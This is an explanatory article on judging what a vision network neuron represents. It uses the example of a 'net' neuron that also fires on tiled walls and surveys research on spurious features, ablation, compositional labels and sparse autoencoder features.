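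Images from modern generators look far more like photographs, but a neuron may still respond to them differently. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, from August 2026, paired 793 photographs of scenes with generated versions containing the same kinds of objects. Of 64 neurons in an InceptionV3 network, 42 had a lower average activation on images generated from text than on the photographs, and 53 had a lower average activation on images generated from both the photograph and text.

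Those counts include every neuron with a lower average, even when the difference was only 0.003. Chance alone would give about 32 of the 64 neurons a lower average, so the first result is modest and the second is much stronger. Among neurons whose labels matched an object in the photograph, the photograph activated the neuron more strongly in 65.7% of comparisons with text-based images and 74.0% of comparisons with photograph-based images.

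Some of the paper's more dramatic figures come from how the researchers chose the neurons. When they selected neurons that already fired strongly on the photograph, the photograph gave the higher activation in up to 95.9% of comparisons. Choosing neurons for a high value on one image makes a lower value on the other likely, whether or not that other image is artificial. The researchers also counted how many of the neurons that fired on the photograph also fired on the generated version. This count can't exceed the number that fired on the photograph, so any difference had to favour the photograph.

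Loss of image quality explains part of the effect. Strong blur also changed the activations, and some of the photograph-based images had visible distortions. But mild blur and moderate JPEG compression did not fully reproduce the pattern. The generated images may also have differed in lighting, composition or style.

An editing test needs a control image that has been through the same generator without the change of interest, because the generator itself can alter the activation. Suppose a photograph of a net gives an activation of 4.0, a generated copy with the mesh gives 3.0, and a generated copy without the mesh gives 2.8. The generator accounts for 1.0 of the total fall of 1.2, and removing the mesh accounts for only 0.2. Without the control, the whole fall would seem to come from the mesh. For simple changes, such as blurring the mesh or altering its spacing, researchers can use ordinary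 image-editing software instead of a generator.

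## Checking whether the false positive changes the network's answer

A tiled wall that activates a "net" neuron is a false positive for that neuron, but the network may still classify the wall correctly because hundreds of other neurons also contribute to the answer. Conversely, a neuron that activates only on nets might lead the network to label a photograph of a fishing net "volleyball". The neuron's label and the network's answer therefore need separate tests.

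### How the final layer adds up activations

The last 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 feed directly into its scoring step. To calculate the score for class $k$, the network multiplies the activation $a_j$ of each neuron by a weight $w_{kj}$, then adds the products and a constant $b_k$:

$$f_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j(x)$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Neuron 465 is in this layer, so its contribution to the "volleyball" score is a single weight times a single activation. (Kondapaneni and colleagues measured something else, the neuron's importance for reproducing a pattern in another network.)

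Suppose only three neurons affect the "volleyball" score, and the constant is zero.

| Neuron | Weight for "volleyball" | Activation on a match | Activation on a tiled wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net mesh | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Athletes in a hall | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hands at a net | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The match scores 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 for "volleyball" and the wall scores 4. If the best other class scores 6 on both photographs, the network classifies the match as "volleyball" but not the wall. The mesh neuron fires as strongly on the wall as on the net, but the network's answer for the wall is still right.

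If the mesh neuron's weight rises from 1 to 2, the match scores 15 and the wall scores 8, so the network labels the wall "volleyball". No activation changes, so the neuron's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. A test on photographs of matches wouldn't reveal the new error either, because the network classifies the match correctly with both weights.

Real networks use the same neuron for many classes. If the mesh neuron also had a weight of 3 for "chainlink fence", the wall would add 4 to the "volleyball" score at the original weight and 12 to the "chainlink fence" score, so the false positive would favor "chainlink fence" over "volleyball". The neuron's effect on the choice between two classes depends on how much it changes the gap between their scores, which is the difference between its two weights times its activation.

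### Core and spurious attributes

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) sorts the visual attributes a network uses into two kinds. A core attribute is always part of the object, while a spurious one often appears with the object but isn't part of it, like fingers for the class "band aid". By this definition, even a real net is spurious for ImageNet's "volleyball" class, because the class is named after the ball and nets only appear near it. A tiled wall is connected to the ball even less directly, through its resemblance to a net.

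They used a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. Neurons in such "robust" networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each class, they took the images that the network assigned to it and averaged the activation of each of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. They multiplied each average by the neuron's weight for the class and kept the five neurons with the highest results.

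Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each neuron from the five images in a class that most activated it. They also saw activation maps showing where in each image the neuron was active, and copies of the images altered to increase the activation. The workers decided whether the highlighted pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became the neuron's label. Across 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-neuron pairs spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

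Singla and Feizi extended each judgement to the 65 images in the class that most activated the neuron. To check this, workers compared the top five of these images with the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons a majority saw the same pattern in both. The researchers could then use the activation maps as masks on 52,521 images without marking any by hand.

They then added random noise inside the masks and measured how often other networks still gave the right class. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, but noise on core regions such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature. Across all classes, four ordinary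 networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

The noise test shows that water helps the network recognise a drake, but not that the network would classify an empty pond as one. The workers also saw only images that the network had assigned to the class in question, so they could not have seen a wall that it had classified as something else.

### Features that are enough on their own

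In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for images that contain a spurious feature but not the object. They call the feature harmful if it is enough to make a network predict the object's class anyway. For example, several networks classified a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird" and graffiti with no train as "freight car". They even classified bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

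Instead of single neurons, the researchers studied combinations of neurons that vary together. For each training image of a class, they listed the products $w_{kj}\, a_j$ that make up its score. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists differ most from one image to another. The class score becomes

$$f_k(x) = \bar{f}_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

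where $\bar{f}_k$ is the average score of the class's training images and $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds or subtracts for image $x$.

Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the "hummingbird" score when a feeder is visible and 1 when it isn't, and half the training images show a feeder. Together they add 4 on average. Because they rise and fall together, they form one component, which adds 2 to that average when a feeder is visible and subtracts 2 when it isn't. In the real data, a feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird images.

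For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation. They generated an image to maximise each component, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. One person examined these images along with the training images that scored highest on each component. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

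To test spurious features on real photographs, the researchers ranked the 9 million images in OpenImages by the value of a component. They built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 classes. For each image, two people had to agree that it showed the spurious feature but not the object, and at least two of four networks had to have assigned it to the object's class.

The search for the bird-feeder component returned many photographs of red flowers, which the networks also classified as hummingbirds. The flowers may have produced this answer because they look like the parts of feeders that imitate flowers. But hummingbirds also visit real flowers, so the networks may have learned to associate flowers themselves with hummingbirds.

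Neuhaus and colleagues scored each network by the chance that it gives a class a higher probability for a real photograph of that class than for an image with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the average score over the 100 classes for networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and for the same designs trained first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

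| Network | 1,000 classes only | Larger version first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |

The larger version has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, which probably helps a network distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

A network can score high and still misclassify many images, because the score only compares probabilities. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill" but classified at least 71% of the images of handwriting without a quill as quills. The test set, however, is biased toward errors because it includes only images that had already fooled at least two networks, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary photograph of handwriting would cause the error.

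### Several neurons with the same images

Neuhaus and colleagues also found that several of the neurons Singla and Feizi had selected often had the same top images. For "badger", three of the five neurons had the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons had very similar top images, but workers had judged three of the neurons spurious and one core. Three of these four decisions were by three votes to two, so the labels probably differ more because the images were hard to judge than because the neurons differ.

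Principal components overlap less than neurons because each has to capture variation that the others don't. The worst class for neurons had 28 cases in which two neurons shared a top image, while the worst class for components had 10 such cases. Overlap also affects any attempt to remove a neuron, since other neurons may supply the same evidence.

### Generating the suspected feature

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) tested spurious features by adding them to photographs. The method repeatedly adjusts the inputs to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to raise or lower a chosen neuron's activation. A penalty for changing the main object keeps most of the edits in the background.

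Singla and Feizi's workers had judged one neuron spurious for "fiddler crab". Raising its activation made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" rose and fell sharply with the neuron's activation.

Augustin and colleagues also tested components from *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They altered photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to maximise a component of the class "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the network classified both images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

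Maximising the component was bound to raise the shark score, because the component is one of the terms in that score. The useful finding is that changing the water was enough. An equivalent test for a "net" neuron would be to start with an image of a bare wall, change it to raise the neuron's activation, and see whether the network's answer becomes "volleyball" before a recognisable net appears.

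Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of each neuron's activation map lay outside the main object in the edited images. The share was 77% to 86% for four spurious neurons and 31% to 50% for four core ones. The penalty steers changes into the background, which inflates both ranges, but it applied equally to both groups. A more basic limitation is that the method can only produce what the generator can draw.

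### Results for recent models

Many recent tests use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. These tests check the answer directly, without identifying the neurons responsible.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used new images for the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. For each class, GPT-4 suggested cues that often appear with the object, and a detector ranked images by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers then asked models whether the object was present in the 50 images that showed the cue most clearly and the 50 that showed it least clearly. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

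| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

The cue made a false "yes" roughly 10 to 26 times as common. These figures are for the cue with the largest effect on each model and class, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. Hosseini and colleagues caution that the results can't rank the models, so Qwen3.5's higher error rate doesn't show that it is worse than its predecessor. Telling a model which cue to ignore did little to help.

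*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for pictures that make a model wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether an object is present. It first generated images that fooled a model while an object detector found no sign of the object. These served only as queries to find similar real photographs, so the final evidence didn't depend on artificial pictures. Across 380 objects and three models, the search found more than 950,000 images in about 19,000 groups. In a manual check of a sample, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

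Some groups seem to show features that often appear with the object, such as water cannons for "fireboat", while others are closer to look-alikes, such as natural waterfalls for "dam". The researchers also built a hard test from images that had fooled two other models. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" on 76.7% of the images without the object, and the small model PaliGemma 2 did so on 40.9%.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models and found that even the best frequently relied on spurious cues. Further training on synthetic examples helped with cues the models hadn't encountered before, but lowered their overall performance. The models named in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to today's strongest systems.

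### When a mesh is good evidence

Mesh is real evidence for a net, so a response to it isn't a fault in itself. In the earlier example, firing at the strict threshold multiplied the odds of a net by 120. Networks usually convert scores to probabilities so that the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The neuron should then add ln 120, or about 4.8, to the gap between the "net" and "no net" scores. If 1% of photographs show a net, this raises the probability of a net to 55%, so the answer still depends on other neurons.

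If the neuron added 10 instead, it would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and raise the probability above 99%. The neuron's response would be the same, but the network would be far too confident. Several neurons that respond to the same mesh can also make the network overconfident if each has the full weight, because the network then adds the same evidence several times.

A weight that suits one set of images can be wrong for another. For example, a weight learned from sports photographs would be too large for photographs of bathrooms, where grids are common and nets are rare.

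Context can also be the only evidence available. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the puck in ImageNet's "puck" photographs is often too small to see, or missing from the cropped image. A network can classify these images correctly by detecting the ice hockey players, but it will then also label images of players without a puck as "puck".

A wrong answer is most clearly a fault when the network could have given a better one. A network limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't answer "bird feeder" for a photo of only a feeder, so "hummingbird" may be the closest available class, although the network should have low confidence in it. When the network answers "hummingbird" for a bee on a feeder, the right class exists and the bee is visible, but the feeder influences the answer more.

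### Removing the neuron and comparing answers

Ablation means removing a neuron's influence and measuring what changes. For a suspected false positive, the test could go as follows:

1. Collect photographs of real targets and of look-alikes that activate the neuron about equally. For neuron 465, these might be volleyball matches and tiled walls.
2. For each photograph, record the network's answer, the "volleyball" score and the highest score of any other class.
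3. Fix the neuron's activation at the same value for every photograph and record these again. Zero is the simplest choice, but the neuron's median activation is safer if it is rarely at zero.
4. Repeat with several other neurons that have similar activations, to see how much change is normal.
5. Compare the changes for matches with the changes for walls.

For a neuron in the last layer, step 3 is simple arithmetic, since each class score changes by the neuron's weight times the change in activation. For an earlier neuron, the rest of the network has to run again. In the invented example, where the best other class scores 6, setting the mesh neuron to zero gives these "volleyball" scores:

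| Mesh weight | Match, before | Match, after | Wall, before | Wall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

In each row, the match and the wall lose the same number of points. With a weight of 1, neither answer changes, so the false positive is harmless for these photographs. With a weight of 2, the wall's score drops below 6, which corrects the network's wrong answer, while the match's score stays above 6. This is good evidence that the neuron causes the error and that the network can recognise the match without it.

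If removing the neuron also made the network misclassify real volleyball matches, the network would need the neuron, and reducing its weight or training on more images of grids would be better than removing it. If the network still labeled the wall "volleyball", other neurons would have to be responsible, and the next step would be to remove all the neurons that fire on the same walls together.

Neuhaus and colleagues' repair method, SpuFix, is an ablation of this kind. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. They tested it on 30 photographs of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags, which they had selected without using any network. Without SpuFix, their robust ResNet-50 classified 21 of these as hummingbirds, gondolas or flagpoles. With it, the number fell to 7. Accuracy across all of ImageNet fell from 57.4%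 to 56.8%, partly because some test images don't visibly contain the labeled object.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) ablated sparse autoencoder features, rather than neurons, in a vision transformer. In one image of a freight car, the "freight car" feature depended mainly on earlier features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Removing the graffiti feature and a spurious feature for each of six other classes raised the average Spurious ImageNet score for the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 that SpuFix achieved using all the training images of each class.

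Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the seven classes could have fallen much further. These classes have 350 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so even if the network got all of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.7 percentage points. A drop of 0.1 points is about 50 images, which would be one in seven of the 350 if all the new errors were in those classes. An ablation test should therefore measure accuracy on the affected classes separately.

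## Deciding what the neuron may be said to represent

After the checks, a researcher should know which images activate the "net" neuron, which feature of those images activates it, and whether its response affects the network's output. The researcher then has four options for the label, which the table applies to neuron 465.

| Choice | Wording for neuron 465 | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
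| Keep the object label and state its error rates | "Volleyball net", with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate | Few false positives on the kind of images where people will use the label |
| Describe the visual pattern | "High-contrast mesh edge" | The neuron fires on meshes of many kinds and stops when the mesh goes, whatever the object |
| Use a compound label | "Mesh OR ball in the air" | Each trigger fires the neuron without the other |
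| Study another unit | A combination of neurons, or an SAE feature | No short label predicts the neuron well, and the other unit does better on new images |

Kondapaneni and colleagues did not collect this evidence, so the choice for neuron 465 is still open.

### Keeping the name "net"

An object label with error rates is good enough for people who will only use it on images like those used to measure the rates. For example, in a collection of sports photographs where 30% show a net, 98% of the photographs that activate the invented net neuron above its strict threshold would show a net.

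Suppose half of all bathroom photographs show tiles or some other grid, and one in 10,000 shows a net. Since the neuron fires on 80% of grids, it would fire on at least 40% of the photographs. Its predictive value, the share of those photographs that show a net, would be about 0.015%.

The label "net" doesn't explain why the neuron responds to grids, even when error rates are given for each kind of image. Someone who knows the error rate for tiles still can't predict how the neuron will respond to the strings of a tennis racket.

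### One visual meaning under the wrong name

A visual description might predict the response to the racket. At the strict threshold, the invented neuron fired on 600 of 1,000 images of nets, 400 of 500 images of grids without a net, and 95 other images. Here is how three labels score on those counts.

| Label | Hit rate | Predictive value | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 60% | 55% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
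| Grid without a net | 80% | 37% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mesh (both kinds) | 67% | 91% | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Of the 495 false positives under the name "net", 400 count as hits if the neuron is named "mesh" instead. If edits confirmed that the crossing lines caused the response in both groups, the neuron would have one consistent visual meaning and the wrong object name, rather than being polysemantic.

A neuron that responds to several kinds of object may be detecting a visual feature they share, or the objects may have no obvious feature in common. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) shows a neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer that fires on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a neuron in a ResNet-18 as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images all show vertical rails, for which the probe set had no label. By contrast, *Interpreting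 Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. No obvious visual description covers all of these.

The first kind is common. Mu and Andreas examined 128 random neurons and judged 40 of them polysemantic. Another 28 responded to visually consistent images but had descriptions made of unrelated words, like the rails neuron. Of the 68 neurons whose descriptions joined unrelated things, about 41% therefore had a single visual meaning. A list of unrelated object names is weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

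These were judgements by eye, however, and a person who wants to find a shared pattern usually can. Dog noses and metal poles, for example, are both shiny. A description should therefore fit the images that suggested it and also predict which new images will activate the neuron and which will not. If the neuron represents "mesh", it should respond to chain-link fences, graph paper and racket strings, but not to parallel stripes or a plain banner hung between the same fence posts.

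The label "high-contrast mesh edge" makes further predictions, and each word needs its own test. "High-contrast" should be dropped if the neuron responds as strongly to a faint net as to a bold one. "Edge" should also be dropped if a crop from the middle of the net activates the neuron as strongly as a crop that includes the border.

The mesh reading fits the reported response to volleyballs high in the air less well, because a ball has no mesh. Shortening the description to "high-contrast edge" would cover the ball, but it would also predict responses to lamp posts, door frames and most other objects, and far fewer of its predictions would be correct. The mesh reading could still hold if the neuron is responding to girders in the ceiling rather than to the ball.

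The balls may also have little to do with neuron 465. Kondapaneni and colleagues examine the images for which a weighted sum of one network's neurons overestimates a pattern in another network. If the balls come from those images, any neuron in the sum could be responsible. If neuron 465's own activation stays high on pictures of balls with the ceiling painted out, the neuron has a second trigger and the label "mesh" is incomplete.

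A vision-language model can suggest descriptions to test. Kondapaneni and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o two collages for a pattern related to barbells, one of images where the pattern was strongest and one of images where a second network had overestimated it. The output described both collages as centred on weightlifting and gyms, but only the first as emphasising people lifting. Because this description identified a shared topic rather than a shared appearance, a prompt about nets and tiles should ask specifically about lines, shapes and textures.

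### Compound labels and how to search for them

Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection from single labels to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. They call these formulas compositional explanations. They used the last 512 channels of a ResNet-18, the same part of the same design as neuron 465, but in a network trained to recognise scenes. The probe set had 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. The search goes as follows:

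1. Score every single label by IoU, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with one more label, using OR, AND or AND NOT. Calculate the IoU of every result and keep the ten best formulas.
3. Repeat step 2 up to a maximum length, then take the formula with the highest IoU.

This is a beam search, which builds only on the best formulas found so far instead of trying every one. The paper's main example is neuron 483.

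| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

OR adds the pixels labelled "river" to those labelled "water", and AND NOT removes any that are also labelled "blue". The result describes a neuron for water that isn't blue, such as a muddy river or a green pond. Most of the score comes from "water" alone, and the other two labels together add only 0.02. (Elsewhere the paper gives the full formula an IoU of 0.13.)

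Oikarinen and Weng list two other names for what appears to be the same neuron, "kayaking" from CLIP-Dissect and "water" from Network Dissection. An image of a brown river without boats would help choose between the formula and "kayaking", because the formula predicts a strong response and "kayaking" doesn't.

Mu and Andreas tested the colour in a different way. Neuron 483 adds to the score for the scene "swimming hole", so they turned the water blue in a photograph of one. Several networks then classified the scene as "grotto" instead of "swimming hole". This makes the "NOT blue" part more believable, but most of those networks don't contain neuron 483, so the edit may reveal a bias in the training photographs they share. Measuring the neuron's activation before and after the edit would have been a more direct test.

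Longer formulas can correct a label that is too narrow. Network Dissection labeled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula raised the IoU to 0.17 by adding baseball fields and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and excluding football fields. A person reading that list would probably write "sports court or pitch", which is shorter and predicts how the neuron will respond to a sport that isn't on the list.

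The method can only use words in the probe set, and the four kinds of label here did not include textures. A mesh neuron could not have got the label "grid". It would more likely have got something like "net OR fence OR window", which would make it look polysemantic even though it responds to a single texture.

On the invented counts, "net OR grid" scores the same as "mesh" because both labels cover the same 1,500 photographs. Only tests on new objects can show which label fits better. If racket strings and wire baskets also activate the neuron, "mesh" is the better label. An OR label is right when the triggers are separate, for example if neuron 465 fires on a mesh without a ball and also on a ball against a plain sky.

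### When a longer formula only fits the probe set

Raising the maximum length can't lower the best possible score, because every shorter formula remains available. Some of the gain may come from coincidences in the probe set.

The three invented photographs used earlier to explain IoU show how this happens. The neuron fired on a close-up net and a tiled wall but not on a distant net, and "net" had an IoU of 0.20. Suppose the tiles cover 1,200 pixels of the wall photograph, including the 1,000 on which the neuron fires.

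| Formula | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 900 | 4,600 | 0.20 |
| net OR tile | 1,900 | 4,800 | 0.40 |
| (net OR tile) AND NOT stadium | 1,900 | 3,800 | 0.50 |

Adding "tile" to the formula describes something the neuron does, but adding "AND NOT stadium" helps only because it excludes the one stadium photograph, where the neuron missed 1,000 pixels of a distant net. The formula implies that stadiums matter, but the neuron probably missed the net just because the net was too small.

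A real search has enormous scope for such accidents. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the number of possible formulas with up to $n$ labels, where $m$ is the number of labels available and $c$ the number of connectives:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{\,k-1} \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} (m - i)$$

With 1,105 labels and three connectives, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three labels, counting different orders separately.

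Mu and Andreas report that the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, an increase of 68%. They chose and scored the formulas on the same images, so an unknown part of that increase is accidental. They also found that 42% of single labels were assigned to only one neuron, compared with 97% of formulas with up to three labels, and took this as a sign that neurons are specialised. But with billions of formulas to choose from, even two neurons that do nearly the same thing would seldom get the same formula.

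La Rosa and Gilpin addressed a different weakness, which is that a beam search can discard the beginning of what would have become the best formula. They found that when labels overlapped, 10% to 40% of its results were not the best available. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula and takes a similar amount of time. It doesn't address accidental fit, though, since the formula with the highest IoU on a probe set may get part of its score from one stadium.

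A simple precaution is to choose the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half. Fong and Vedaldi split the images this way when picking the best single neuron for each concept. Editing an image is a better way to test a suspicious term. For example, pasting a large, clear net into a stadium photograph would show whether "AND NOT stadium" describes the neuron's behavior.

### Combinations of neurons

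If no short label predicts a neuron well, the neuron may be the wrong thing to name. Fong and Vedaldi approached the problem from the side of the concept, and asked how well one neuron can locate a dog or a wheel compared with a weighted combination of all the neurons in its layer. For each concept, they learned one weight $w_k$ per neuron from labelled images. The combination marks a pixel if

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}(A_k > T_k)\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

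Here $\mathbb{1}(A_k > T_k)$ is 1 if neuron $k$ is above its threshold at that pixel and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A second version used average activations to decide whether the concept was anywhere in the image. For the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, the table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron on new images.

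| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Recognise it in the image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

In networks trained on labelled images, combinations of neurons located concepts two to four times as well on average as single neurons. The size of this gain is more informative than its direction, because a single neuron is itself a combination with only one nonzero weight. Where single neurons did better, the concepts were mostly very small objects or had few training images. In the fifth layer, combinations located parts and materials best with about 8 neurons, objects with 16 and colours with 128. Recognising most kinds of concept took about 50 neurons.

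The best single neuron also marked none of the object's pixels in a large share of the images that contained a dog or a train.

If a weighted combination of neurons detects an object well, the layer contains information about that object. This does not show that later layers use the information in the same way, because the researchers chose the weights. Combining neurons also does not change what each one represents. Suppose neuron 465 has an activation of 4 on both nets and tiled walls, and a "bathroom tile" neuron has an activation of 0 on nets and 3 on walls. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 4 for nets and 1 for walls. The combination detects nets better than either neuron alone, but neuron 465 still responds to the mesh pattern in both nets and walls.

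The same experiments also provide some evidence that single neurons matter. For 82% of concepts, fifth-layer neurons that located the concept better on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination.

### Directions and human judgement

Activation space has one axis for each neuron, so a list of weights, one per neuron, defines a direction in it. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for meaningful directions without labels. They grouped images with similar activation patterns into clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction and each neuron by the average similarity between the five images that activated it most strongly.

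Whether a neuron like 465 appears to represent one thing depends on how similarity between images is measured. Klindt and colleagues compared three measures: average colour, visual structure as estimated by another network, and whether two images belong to the same class. Nets and tiled walls would probably be alike in structure but belong to different classes, so the mesh neuron would look consistent when judged by structure and polysemantic when judged by class.

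To check the structural measure, the researchers used data from an earlier study in which people saw a neuron's strongest and weakest images and chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. A program did the same task by picking the image that looked more like the strong ones. Its agreement with people reached an AUC of 0.71 (chance is 0.5) in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was weaker in later layers. The main comparison therefore used an early layer, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. The 256 directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons.

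The human data covered only neurons, so no person judged whether the directions were easier to understand. The gap also appeared in untrained networks, so at least some of it comes from the images or the clustering and not from anything the network learned. Clustering groups images with similar activations, so it isn't surprising that a cluster's top images look alike.

A smaller experiment by Klindt and colleagues is more useful for deciding when to give up on a neuron. They added the activations of every pair of neurons and checked whether the images that activated the sum were more consistent than those that activated the more consistent neuron of the pair. For most pairs they were less consistent, and the neurons that were already consistent had the least to gain. If "mesh" turns out to predict neuron 465 well, adding other neurons' activations to its own will probably make the result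 harder to describe.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that directions can have several meanings too. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number leaves their direction unchanged, but doing so for a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. The paper proposes describing regions of activation space where the network behaves like a single linear function. These regions match the network's behaviour more exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody could name them individually.

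### Do SAE features have fewer false positives?

Features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), such as the "spider web" feature, offer a compromise. Each can be examined like a neuron, and if a mesh neuron mixed several things, an SAE might separate them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared SAE features with the original neurons in CLIP, using a monosemanticity score. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted toward pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. The best SAE feature in each layer scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the SAE's design and size, while the best original neuron scored 0.01. With the same number of units, about 90% of SAE features scored higher than the neurons. In a 1,000-question test, people saw the top images of two units and chose the more focused set, and their choices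 matched the score 79% of the time.

Much of that gap could come from sparsity alone. The score rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, so an ordinary neuron that is moderately active on most images gets values near the middle. Suppose ten images out of 1,000 show nets and have an activation of 1, while the rest have 0.5. Pairs of net images then carry less than 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the similarity of random photographs, even though the ten strongest images all show nets. An SAE feature with the same top ten and zero everywhere else gets its whole score from the net images.

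In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem, which is that the score, averaged over all units, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. The score was designed for single units, not for whole SAEs, but an average that barely changes with training is weak evidence that training made the units meaningful.

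They proposed two tests of their own, which are closer to counting false positives. The first compares the images that activate a feature with human annotations, such as "striped belly" for birds, and calculates an F1 score. The second changes one attribute in a photograph with an image editor and checks whether the matching features switch on or off as they should. Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

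The results for single features were mixed. Groups of up to three features, counted as active if any one of them fired, matched the annotations better than the best single feature. For example, "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. On the bird photographs, even the groups matched the annotations much less well than a weighted combination of CLIP's original outputs trained on those annotations. Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits.

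Splitting can also replace false positives with misses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes how a broad feature can stop firing on part of its own concept, because training penalises activating a broad and a narrow feature together. An SAE might therefore learn a "mesh" feature that doesn't fire on volleyball nets because a separate "volleyball net" feature covers them. The narrow feature would have few false positives, but "mesh" would miss many images where people would expect a strong response.

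SAE features also misfire on unfamiliar images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 name each feature from the 25 images that activated it most strongly. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the names of the most active features fitted new images. The share that fitted is close to a positive predictive value, and it was higher for familiar kinds of image than for new classes or distorted photographs, especially in later layers. GPT-5.5 was told to reject only names that clearly did not apply, so its judgements were lenient.

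*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) names features without using the images that activate them most. It gives a vision-language model a blank white image, artificially activates one SAE feature, and has the model describe the image. The blank image removes objects that merely appear beside the feature in photographs. The method doesn't settle whether "net" or "grid" is the better word for a mesh, because the answer still depends on which word the language model tends to use.

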